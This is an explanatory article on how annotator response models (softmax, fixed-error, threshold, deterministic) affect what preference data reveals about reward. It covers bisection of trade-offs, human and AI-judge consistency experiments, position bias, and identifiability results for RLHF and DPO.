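The softmax, fixed-error and threshold annotators all sometimes pick the worse option, which is why people confuse them. Any of them could have an overall error rate of 10 percent. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare error rates on close pairs and lopsided ones. Mixing random answers into the softmax rule doesn't destroy its cardinal information. If 10 percent of the answers are random, a developer who knows that share can recover σ by subtracting 0.05 from the choice probability and dividing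 by 0.9.

### Unrelated responses: sorting

If the developer knows nothing about the responses except the annotator's choices between them, learning a deterministic annotator's ranking is the same task as sorting a list. Three responses have six possible orders, and n responses have n! (the product of the whole numbers up to n). In the worst case, each comparison rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so the developer needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, rounded up.

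The developer can come close to this bound by inserting the responses one at a time into a sorted list, repeatedly comparing each new response with the middle one in the range where it could still belong.

| Responses | Lower bound | Insertion, worst case | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 22 | 25 | 45 |
| 100 | 525 | 573 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 8,977 | 499,500 |

The method saves so many comparisons because deterministic choices are transitive. If the annotator picks A over B and B over C, the developer knows the annotator would pick A over C. Once the list is in order, the developer can predict every remaining answer, so further questions about the same responses provide no new information.

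### Responses with features: cutting the space of weights

Deterministic choices can reveal more than an order if the developer knows how the responses differ. Suppose that each response has a list of measurable features φ, such as its number of correct facts and its length, and that its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m.

The developer can measure the features but doesn't know the weights w. If the annotator chooses i over j, then w·(φ_i − φ_j) ≥ 0. Each question divides the space of possible weights into two half-spaces with a flat boundary between them, and the developer learns from the annotator's answer which half-space contains the true weights.

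Doubling all the weights leaves every choice the same, so only their proportions matter. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) therefore fixes the length of w at 1. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) instead assumes that the weights are not negative and sum to 1. With three features, the possible weights then form a triangle. Each question corresponds to a line across the triangle, and the answer rules out the weights on one side. An answer halves the remaining area only if the developer picks a question whose line runs through the middle of it.

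### Finding an exchange rate by bisection

Take an annotator who cares about correctness and brevity, with

r = w_c × (correct facts) − w_b × (words).

The exchange rate k = w_c/w_b is the number of extra words that the annotator will accept for one more correct fact. Suppose that it is 45.3, and that the developer knows only that it lies between 0 and 128. The developer writes two responses, one of which has an extra correct fact and L extra words. The annotator picks the longer response if k is greater than L and the shorter one if k is less than L. Setting L to the middle of the remaining range each time gives:

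| Question | Extra words for one extra fact | Choice | Remaining range for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Shorter | 0 to 64 |
| 2 | 32 | Longer | 32 to 64 |
| 3 | 48 | Shorter | 32 to 48 |
| 4 | 40 | Longer | 40 to 48 |
| 5 | 44 | Longer | 44 to 48 |
| 6 | 46 | Shorter | 44 to 46 |
| 7 | 45 | Longer | 45 to 46 |

Seven questions narrow a range of 128 words to one word. An eighth could test whether k is above 45.5 by offering two extra facts for 91 extra words. In general, the number of questions needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the starting range to the desired range.

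The developer can now compare reward differences. Suppose response A has four correct facts in 90 words, B has three in 90 words, and C has three in 113 words. A's advantage over B is one fact, which is worth 45 to 46 words, and B's advantage over C is being 23 words shorter. The reward difference between A and B is therefore between 1.96 and 2 times the difference between B and C. If the annotator had only compared these three responses with each other, the developer would have learned only their order.

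The method extends to many features. Ge and colleagues bisect the weight space one dimension at a time until the remaining region fits in a small box whose center is within ε of the true weights. They prove that the number of questions grows in proportion to m log(√m/ε). For ten features and an error of 0.01, exact halving takes about eight questions in each of nine dimensions, or 72 in all. Shi and Knox instead choose each question so that its boundary passes through a center of the whole remaining region, with a similar bound on the number of questions. An earlier method, in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), looks for the question that removes the most volume even if the annotator gives the less informative answer.

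### When the questions are badly chosen or the answers are wrong

All these methods let the developer invent the options, and Shi and Knox compare their questions to asking someone "would you rather". A developer with an existing dataset may have no useful trade-offs in it. Ge and colleagues imagine data in which one option in every pair is better on every feature. A deterministic annotator always picks a response that is both more correct and shorter, whatever the exchange rate between correctness and length, so the developer learns nothing about the weights even from unlimited pairs of this kind. The developer could still perfectly predict the annotator's choices in similar pairs.

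A softmax annotator's choices on those same pairs would reveal the exchange rate. The log-odds for one extra fact at equal length are βw_c, and the log-odds for being ten words shorter with equal facts are 10βw_b. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by ten gives k, even though no pair required a choice between more facts and fewer words.

Bisection also depends on every answer being correct. Suppose the annotator mistakenly picks the longer response in the first question in the table. The developer then searches between 64 and 128. All later answers correctly favor the shorter response, so the search ends between 64 and 65. The answers never contradict each other, because each question splits a range in which both answers are still possible. Shi and Knox count this guaranteed consistency as an advantage of their method, but it can also hide a wrong answer. *Robust Reward Alignment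 via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) warns that methods of this kind are highly vulnerable to false answers unless designed to guard against them.

A fixed-error annotator with ε = 0.1 answers all seven questions correctly only 48 percent of the time. Ge and colleagues propose repeating each question and taking the majority answer. Asking each question five times, for 35 answers in total, raises the chance that all seven majorities are correct to 94 percent. This works only if the errors are independent across repetitions. If an annotator misreads a response the same way every time, the majority answer will still be wrong.

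With a softmax annotator, the two responses approach equal reward as the search nears k, and the choices approach a 50/50 split, so each new question needs more repetitions. Ge and colleagues stop searching along a dimension when no clear majority emerges, because the lack of a majority is evidence that the boundary is close to the true weights.

With a threshold annotator, the developer can estimate k more precisely by asking about more extra facts at once. If the annotator can't detect differences worth less than 5 words, questions about one extra fact can't narrow k beyond the range from 40.3 to 50.3. For ten extra facts, the annotator is undecided between 448 and 458 extra words, which puts k between 44.8 and 45.8.

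### Why trade-offs can reveal magnitudes

The calculation assumed that reward is additive in the features, so that an extra fact adds the same amount of reward however long the response is. It also assumed that each extra fact adds as much reward as the last and each extra word subtracts as much as the last. The theory of additive conjoint measurement shows that the developer can drop the second assumption. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits the theory to work by the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960 and by Duncan Luce, the author of the choice axiom, and the statistician John Tukey in 1964.

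Conjoint measurement relies on trade-offs (Luce, 1965), so it can be applied to the quality of answers, which people cannot add together as they add lengths by laying rods end to end. Suppose an annotator is indifferent between one fact in 100 words and two facts in 145 words, and also between one fact in 145 words and two facts in 200. Going from 100 to 145 words then lowers reward by as much as going from 145 to 200, because each increase exactly cancels the gain from a second fact. The developer has found two equal steps of reward without assuming that every extra word lowers reward by the same amount.

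Repeating this procedure produces a scale for length, and a similar procedure produces one for facts. Luce and Narens (1983) note that such additive scales are unique up to a positive linear transformation, so only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Uniqueness requires options that vary finely enough to locate the points of indifference. With a limited set of options, a range of scales may fit, just as any value from 45 to 46 fit in the bisection example.

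Deterministic choices can also show that additivity fails. Suppose the annotator is indifferent between one fact in 100 words and two facts in 145, and between two facts in 70 words and three facts in 100. If reward is a function of the number of facts plus a function of length, adding the two equations and canceling the common terms shows that the annotator must also be indifferent between one fact in 70 words and three facts in 145. An annotator who prefers one of these violates additivity. This could happen if, for example, the annotator minds long answers only when they are mostly correct.

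If the choices pass such tests, some additive scale reproduces them, but reward itself may not be additive. Luce and Narens point out that physicists conventionally multiply quantities when they could add the logarithms, and that both forms represent the same order equally well. If the annotator's true reward were exp(r/23) instead of r, every choice in the correctness example would stay the same, and so would the exchange rate of 45.3 words. But the reward difference between the top two of the three responses would be nearly ten times the difference between the bottom two, instead of about twice. The developer can therefore use the exchange rate to find where the annotator's choice switches without assuming that reward is the additive scale, but the ratio of reward differences depends on that assumption.

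Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) uses a single mathematical result to derive cardinal utility, the economist's counterpart of cardinal reward, in three situations: when the options consist of independent factors, like the facts and words here; when choice is random, as it is for a softmax annotator; and when the options are uncertain, as with gambles. A sum over time can help in a similar way. Skalse and colleagues show that when reward adds up over the steps of a trajectory, noiseless comparisons determine it up to a positive factor in some environments.

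It is hard to find features of a language model's responses for which additivity is plausible. Shi and Knox have people choose measurable features before asking any questions, and put any nonlinearity into the features. A neural reward model also computes a weighted sum in its last layer, but it learns both the features and the weights from the same choices. A flexible enough network can represent r or exp(r/23) equally well by learning different features, so its linear last layer doesn't provide the additivity assumption that the bisection example needs.

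## How human and AI annotators respond when tested

The response models make different predictions about an annotator who judges the same pair twice. If the annotator picks the better option with probability p each time, and the two judgments are independent, the answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The table gives this reversal rate for the settings used earlier (β = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 1.5), with exact ties decided by a coin flip.

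| Reward difference | Deterministic | Softmax | Fixed error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 39% | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 21% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 9% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 18% | 0% |

An overall reversal rate, like an overall error rate, can't distinguish the softmax rule from the fixed-error rule, so a researcher needs repeated judgments of both close and lopsided pairs.

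### Repeated choices between lotteries

Most experiments of this kind use lotteries for money. A participant might choose between $9 for certain and an even chance of $20, then face the same choice again later among many others. In studies by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee (1951) and by John Hey and Chris Orme (1994), people often contradicted their earlier choices.

Recent experiments have collected tens of thousands of such choices. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (2024), Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn gave people the same pairs four or twelve times. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025), Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues spread four repetitions of each pair through a session. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2025), Dohmen and Gerasimou also used sets of three and four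 lotteries, and let participants put off a choice at a small expected cost.

| Experiment | People | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicer and colleagues, first | 155 | 47 pairs, 4 times each | Two answers to the same pair matched 80.7% of the time |
| Spicer and colleagues, second | 28 | 72 pairs, 12 times each over three days | Two answers matched 76.0% of the time |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, first | 103 | 37 pairs, 4 times each | All four answers matched in 81.2% of cases |
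| Dohmen and Gerasimou | 308 | 15 sets of lotteries, 5 times each | About a quarter of people followed one ranking throughout |

Four answers are less likely to all match than two are. If all four answers match in 81.2 percent of cases, two answers drawn at random from the same case match 87 to 91 percent of the time. Hey found a similar figure, 89.8 percent, in a 2001 experiment that compared only neighboring rounds.

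Very few people in these experiments were deterministic annotators with no ties. In the experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 100 of the 103 participants contradicted themselves on at least one pair. Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, because Spicer and colleagues had already excluded participants who too often picked a plainly worse lottery. The deterministic rule fits more people if it allows ties. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, about a quarter of the participants followed a single ranking in all 75 decisions, and about half of that group revealed at least one tie. But a softmax annotator with a high β would also rarely choose the lower-reward option in five repetitions, so some of these people may not have been deterministic.

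Spicer and colleagues also tested whether the surrounding questions cause reversals. They repeated whole blocks of choices in either the same order or a different one, and the order made no difference. But answers matched less often when more blocks separated them. Whatever disturbs a choice may therefore last for a while. If so, two judgments made close together are not fully independent, and comparing them makes the annotator seem more precise than they are.

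### How reversals depend on the gap

Reversals become rarer as the gap between the options grows, as the softmax rule predicts. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which 80 people faced each pair of lotteries three times. The average payouts differed by at most $7.25 in the "hard" pairs and by at least $15 in the "easy" pairs. Participants contradicted themselves in over 33 percent of the hard cases and under 7 percent of the easy ones.

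The fixed-error rule cannot produce both figures with one error rate. A fixed-error annotator with error rate ε answers inconsistently across three repetitions with probability 3ε(1 − ε). ε would have to be above 12 percent to match the hard pairs and below 3 percent to match the easy pairs.

Average payouts are only a rough measure of how much a person prefers one lottery to another. Researchers usually estimate that gap from the person's choices, which risks circularity. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Strength of preference and decisions under risk*, point out that the gap's effect on risky choices was largely untested, because researchers fit models that already assume it. To avoid this, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated each participant's utilities from 20 pairs that they did not repeat, then used the estimates to predict behavior on the 37 repeated pairs. Participants were less consistent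 on pairs with a small estimated gap.

In Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, answers matched clearly more often when the average payouts were further apart. In their second, a conventional test found a small effect, but a Bayesian analysis favored no effect by about twelve to one. The results may differ because the second experiment used a wider variety of lotteries, for which average payout may be a poorer guide to what people want.

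Agranov and Ortoleva had suggested instead that people reverse their choices because they randomize on purpose. To test this, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let participants set their own odds by choosing an urn with between zero and four balls for each lottery. These odds did not match how often participants chose each lottery over four repeated choices, although an exact match was possible. Participants did choose to randomize more often when they were close to indifferent. But in a further experiment with 221 people, participants chose a coin flip that cost money only 4.5 percent of the time.

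These experiments are strong evidence against a constant error rate, but much weaker evidence for the logistic curve. Any response curve that rises with the gap, including Thurstone's normal curve, predicts fewer reversals on pairs with larger gaps. The softmax rule also requires the log-odds to grow in proportion to the gap, and a falling reversal rate alone doesn't show that.

### Cycles and practice

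Amos Tversky designed a series of lotteries in 1969 to produce cycles in people's choices. Neighboring lotteries differed so little in the chance of winning that people tended to ignore the difference and take the larger prize. Between the first and last lotteries, the difference was too large to ignore, and some people chose the better chance of winning. Their usual choices therefore formed a cycle, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce. An annotator could do the same with a series of answers in which each is slightly less accurate and noticeably better written than the one before.

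Cycles also arise by chance, as they do for a softmax annotator, and these should become rarer if practice makes people more precise. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that the number of people with intransitive choices fell steadily over five rounds, although nobody received feedback. The share of people whose choices within a round fitted a strict ranking nearly doubled between the first round and the last, to 57.5 percent. This decline in intransitive choices is easier to explain by noise than by a lasting preference for cycles, though some people may still have one.

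Annotators can become more consistent without making better choices. Participants in both experiments by Spicer and colleagues became more consistent as they went on, but in the first experiment they picked the lottery with the higher average payout less often. They moved toward a simpler rule of avoiding the lottery with the greater chance of the worst outcome. If annotators gradually adopt a shortcut such as picking the longer answer, their repeated labels will match more often, and a developer who fits a softmax model will estimate a higher β, even though the labels will contain less information about how good the answers are.

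### Agreement with others and with oneself

Preference datasets for language models rarely contain repeated judgments by the same person, so researchers usually report agreement between annotators. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators label 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, with two annotators for each pair. Annotators could pick either response or state no preference. The two annotators agreed on 59 percent of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40.

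The rate at which annotators agree with each other doesn't determine how often they would repeat their own answers. If 73 percent of all judgments favor response B over response C, two annotators drawn at random agree 61 percent of the time. Annotators would also match their own earlier answers 61 percent of the time if they all followed the same softmax rule, but they would match them every time if the split came only from lasting differences between people.

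The general relation is simple if judgments are independent. Let p_a be the probability that annotator a picks B. Then

average self-agreement − average agreement between annotators = 2 · Var(p_a),

where Var(p_a) is the variance of this probability across annotators. Agreement between annotators is therefore at most a lower bound on self-agreement. To measure self-agreement, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes putting duplicates into each annotator's workload and comparing the two labels. Differences between annotators then drop out, because each annotator serves as their own standard.

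In a small experiment reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history. One response in each pair was written with access to personal details about the participant, and the other was written without it. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
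|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Taken at face value, 68 percent self-agreement corresponds to an annotator who picks the better response 80 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true precision may be higher, because switching to "about the same" also counted as disagreement. Annotators repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones, as the softmax rule predicts, but with so few comparisons, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

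Annotators' answers also depend on the wording and format of the task. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had the same annotators rate each response separately from 1 to 5. An annotator's two ratings implied the same answer as their direct comparison only 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different annotators agreed. In many of the mismatches, the annotator stated a preference in one format but not in the other. Counting those cases as compatible raises the figure to 88 percent. Because the task changed, these figures don't measure how often annotators repeat their own answers to the same question either.

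Annotators can also give very different ratings to the same text. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for identical or nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once in the PRISM dataset. In 136 of 683 such cases, or 20 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A developer can't convert these figures into reversal rates for comparisons, because an annotator who feels more generous one day might raise every score by 20 points and still rank the responses in the same order.

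Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers reflect no preference. The softmax rule doesn't allow for this. If an annotator who has never formed a view of two greetings picks between them at random, the rule implies that the greetings have equal reward. Answers can also depend on irrelevant wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety controls 100 and a differently phrased request for much the same thing 0.

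They also found that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts as less harmful on average, and concluded that the inconsistency is biased in one direction. But random answers might produce the same pattern, because ratings chosen at random from 0 to 100 average about 50 and so lower an annotator's average if most prompts deserve a higher score.

### AI judges and the order of the options

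A language model that acts as a judge computes a probability for each possible answer, such as "A" or "B". If the program running the model always picks the most probable answer, repeating the same question almost always gives the same label, though small numerical differences between runs can change the label when the probabilities are close. This repeatability comes from the program's settings, so it is not evidence of a strong preference for one response.

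A judge may change its answer when the two responses switch order. Developers who know of this problem often run the judge on each pair in both orders, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* do.

The simplest model of such a judge is a deterministic annotator that adds a bonus b to the reward of whichever response comes first and then picks the higher total. It picks the better response in both orders if the reward difference is larger than b, and the first response in both orders if the difference is smaller. When the order is random, its labels look exactly like those of a threshold annotator with δ = b. With b = 1.5 and the usual rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the judge always picks A over B but picks B over C only when B comes first. A label that flips when the responses are swapped therefore indicates that the rewards are close, but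 not necessarily equal.

A developer can learn more from the judge's probabilities than from its answers alone. Suppose the log-odds follow the softmax rule plus the position bonus, with β = 1 and b = 1.5. For B against C, the log-odds in favor of B are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 when B comes first and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when it comes second. Their average is 1, the correct reward difference. Averaging the two probabilities, 0.92 and 0.38, gives 0.65 instead, which would imply a difference of only 0.62. Averaging the log-odds cancels the bonus only if the bonus is the same size in both orders.

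People may also favor a position, but an uneven split between first and second responses doesn't prove it. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose the first response 43 percent of the time and the second 37 percent. They had also given the first responses slightly higher scores when rating each one separately, so the first responses were probably somewhat better.

An AI judge can still disagree with people after correcting for order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge given the user's personal details predicted 59.6 percent of the users' clear preferences, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8 percent. The users' inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. They repeated 73.9 percent of their strong preferences. If the repeated judgments were independent, a model that always predicted each user's more frequent choice could be right about 85 percent of the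 time. The AI evaluators also picked the personalized responses much more often than the users did, and asking the same evaluators again would not remove this error.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that labels from different language models agreed more than labels from different people, and suggest that this may reflect shared bias and a lack of diversity. The models' labels correlated moderately with people's on which response was better, but agreed poorly on how much better it was. Even if a model's probabilities follow a smooth curve, they may therefore be a poor guide to the size of a person's reward differences.

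### Lowering β where bias is likely

Annotators who share a cognitive bias may choose the worse answer more than half the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published in May 2026, proposes using an AI judge to find the choices that are likely to reflect such biases and giving them a lower β in training. The judge estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a bias, and the program sets

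β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the cutoff and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

The experiments used two sets of questions, BRU (205 questions) and CogBias (about 30,000), designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. For each question, the researchers paired the correct or least biased answer with a biased one. They generated the preference labels themselves instead of collecting them from people, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on the labels and a language model on its rewards.

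| Training | Correct answers on CogBias | Correct answers on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | about 2% | 9–10% |
| Varying β | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before any of this training, the language model answered 42.4 percent of the CogBias questions correctly. The improvement over that starting point was statistically significant on CogBias but not on BRU, whose test set had only 21 questions.

Changing β for every label at once did not help, because it rescales the best-fitting reward difference without changing which answer is ahead. Suppose three labels on a pair favor the biased answer and one favors the correct answer. With β = 1, the best fit gives the biased answer a reward 1.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the biased answer's reward is 11 higher. If β is instead 0.05 for the three biased choices and 0.95 for the correct one, the best fit puts the correct answer about 2.5 ahead.

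Used this way, a lower β gives less weight to labels that the judge distrusts. β no longer describes how the annotators choose, because under the softmax rule annotators with any positive β pick the higher-reward option more than half the time, while these simulated annotators pick the biased answer 75 percent of the time.

Much of the improvement depends on the judge correctly identifying the biased answer. When the researchers set β on BRU only by how likely the question was to trigger a bias, regardless of which answer the annotator had chosen, accuracy stayed at about 9 percent. On CogBias, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85 percent accuracy, but by at most one point for the four biases on which the judge did little better than chance.

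The researchers could check the judge because the questions in these experiments had a correct or least biased answer, which a preference between two poems does not. They used 20 labeled examples per bias to correct the judge's scores on CogBias. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism, and defends doing so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

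## What unlimited preference data reveals under each model

Real annotators follow neither rule exactly. But suppose an annotator did follow one of them, and a developer could ask this annotator about every pair as often as needed. Anything the developer still couldn't learn about reward would be due to the rule rather than a lack of data.

### From choice probabilities to reward differences

Under the softmax rule, the probabilities of choosing i over j and j over i have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other cancels it:

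P(i over j) / P(j over i) = exp(βr_i) / exp(βr_j) = exp(β(r_i − r_j)).

Taking logarithms gives

log-odds(i over j) = β(r_i − r_j).

A developer who knows β can divide the log-odds by it to get every reward difference, which determines the rewards up to an added constant. If another set of rewards r′ produces the same probabilities with the same β, then r_i − r_j = r′_i − r′_j for every pair. So r′_i − r_i = r′_j − r_j, meaning the two sets differ by the same amount on every option. If β is unknown, r′ may come with a different precision β′, and the condition becomes β(r_i − r_j) = β′(r′_i − r′_j). Its solutions are r′_i = (β/β′)r_i + c, so the data determine neither the scale of the rewards nor the added constant.

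A deterministic annotator reveals only the order of the rewards, so rewards of 100, 1 and 0 give the same choices as 3, 1 and 0. Asking again about the same three responses can't help, because the developer already knows the answers. To learn magnitudes from this annotator, the developer has to offer other options, such as the trade-offs between facts and words described earlier.

The two models also differ in which pairs the developer has to ask about. Suppose annotators compare A with B and A with C, but never B with C. If the softmax annotator's log-odds of choosing A are 2 against B and 3 against C, B's reward exceeds C's by 1/β. The deterministic annotator picks A both times, so the developer can't tell how B and C rank. According to Sun and colleagues, L. R. Ford Jr. established in 1957 when Bradley–Terry rewards are identifiable. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the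 strength of preferences, gives the usual condition for a fixed set of items: the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from any item to any other. With enough data, a softmax annotator's choices meet this condition whenever comparisons link all the items, because both options in a pair sometimes win. A deterministic annotator's choices never meet it when there are no ties, because no chain of wins leads from the worst item to the best.

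Standard training can achieve the derived result. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the best fit is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. So if some Bradley–Terry model matches those probabilities exactly for the pairs in the data, training a flexible enough reward model on unlimited data can find it.

### A free constant for every prompt

The added constant can differ between prompts, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose the responses to a request for a poem have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and the responses to a request for a bug fix have rewards of 2 and 0. Adding 100 to both bug-fix rewards changes none of the log-odds.

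The developer can still compare the gaps if the annotator has the same β on both prompts. The better bug fix leads the worse one by 2, and the best poem leads the second-best by 2, but the developer can't tell whether the best poem has more reward than the best bug fix. *ResponseRank* extends the point to whole domains. If annotators only compare responses within the same domain, the data give no basis for comparing rewards across domains. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out a theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

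These constants make no difference to the policy that developers train. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent reward functions produce the same softmax choices, as above, and also the same best policy under a KL penalty. That policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

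where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses to x. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/λ), which cancels. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and λ = 1. The trained policy then produces them with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, whether their rewards are 3, 1 and 0 or 103, 101 and 100. Extra reward for every response to a prompt gives the policy no reason to change, because it chooses the response and not the prompt.

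An unknown scale does affect the policy, since only the ratio r/λ enters the formula. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ.

Rafailov and colleagues also run the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is one of the free constants and can be dropped. In the example, the remaining term is 0.93 for A, −1.07 for B and −2.07 for C, which preserves the gaps of 2 and 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this remaining term for the reward in the usual loss, so it can train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

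If the annotator is deterministic, the developer can also stretch or compress the rewards for each prompt separately without changing any label. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses this fact to prove an impossibility theorem. For example, suppose two language models differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better birthday message. A developer who cares mostly about the medical question prefers model 1, and one who cares mostly about the message prefers model 2, but both would label every pair of responses the same way. An algorithm that uses only the labels has to return the same model to both developers, so one of them doesn't get the model they prefer.

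Whitfill and Slocum apply the theorem to RLHF and DPO in general, but their proof assumes that each label depends only on which response is better. If a softmax annotator judged each pair many times with the same β, the log-odds of its choices would show which improvement is larger.

### Reward that accumulates over steps

Most of the exact results on this question come from Skalse and colleagues, who study agents that act over many steps, such as robots. In their setting, each transition from one state to another has a reward. The return of a sequence of transitions is the sum of its rewards, where each reward is multiplied by one more factor of the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, than the reward before it. Annotators compare sequences by their return. The sequences may be complete trajectories, which begin in a starting state and go on forever, or fragments, which are finite and can begin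 in any state.

Skalse and colleagues call reward partially identifiable when several reward functions produce the same data. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all those functions lead to the same result, such as the same best policy.

| Theorem | What the annotator compares | Changes to reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments, by the softmax rule with known β | None |
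| 3.9 | Complete trajectories, by the softmax rule with known β | Moving reward between steps |
| 3.10 | Fragments, without noise | Between "positive scaling only" and "any change that preserves the order and keeps zero at zero", depending on the environment |
| 3.11 | Complete trajectories, without noise | At least moving reward between steps and positive scaling |
| 3.12 | Lotteries over complete trajectories, without noise | Moving reward between steps and positive scaling |

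In every row, the preference data also doesn't determine the rewards of transitions that can't occur. When annotators compare complete trajectories, it also doesn't determine the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach from a starting state.

Theorem 3.8 is surprising, because the softmax annotator's choices between responses always left a constant undetermined. Fragments differ from responses because they can be empty, and an empty fragment has no transitions, so its return is zero by definition. If an annotator with β = 1 picks a single step over doing nothing 88 percent of the time, the step's reward equals the log-odds of that choice, which are about 2. If β were unknown, the scale of the reward would be undetermined. Responses to a prompt have no zero fixed by definition. A developer could include an empty response among the options, but the annotator might not give it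 a reward of zero.

When annotators see only complete trajectories, their preferences can't show which step earned the reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot gets a reward of 4 for reaching a door, then 6 for going through it, and nothing afterwards. The return is 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4. If we add 9 to the reward for reaching the door and subtract 10 from the reward for going through it, the return is 13 + 0.9 × (−4), which is still 9.4. This change is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each transition. Along a trajectory, these terms cancel in the return, except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ has the same value k at every starting state, all returns fall by k and no comparison changes. Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and showed that it never changes which policies are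 optimal.

The shared value k plays the same role as the constants for prompts. There is only one k because Skalse and colleagues let annotators compare trajectories with different starting states. If annotators only compared trajectories from the same starting state, just as they only compare responses to the same prompt, each starting state would have its own constant.

How much noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal about reward depends on what the environment allows annotators to compare. The proof of Theorem 3.10 gives an example at each extreme. In one environment, the agent can repeat either of two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better action once has the same return as taking the worse one twice, so the annotator is indifferent. With γ = 0.9, this tie shows that one reward is 1.9 times the other, leaving only their scale undetermined. In the other environment,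 the agent can take one step with a positive reward, after which all rewards are zero. Every comparison then depends only on whether a fragment contains that step, so the comparisons don't determine the size of its reward.

An annotator's choices can reveal magnitudes even without an exact tie. Suppose the rewards of the two repeatable actions were 1 and 1.5. The annotator would pick two of the better action over three of the worse, since 2.85 is more than 2.71, but would pick four of the worse over two of the better, since 3.44 is more than 2.85. These choices show that the better action's reward is between 1.43 and 1.81 times the other's, and comparing longer runs could narrow the range. As with facts and words in a response, this works because the developer knows how the parts of an option add up.

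Theorem 3.11 lists only some of the changes to the reward that noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories can't detect. Skalse and colleagues show that there are more in some environments, and leave the full list as an open problem.

### Why the noisy annotator reveals more

With unlimited data, a developer can convert a softmax annotator's choice probabilities into a deterministic annotator's choices by rounding every probability above one half to 1 and every probability below one half to 0. The reverse is impossible, because 0.51 and 0.99 both round to 1. The softmax probabilities therefore contain all the information in the deterministic choices, plus the sizes of the differences in reward. Skalse and colleagues use a general version of this argument, which is that whatever is ambiguous in a source of data is also ambiguous in anything computed from it.

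For the same reason, softmax comparisons in their framework always provide enough information to compute an optimal policy for the environment in which the annotator judged, but in some environments noiseless comparisons don't.

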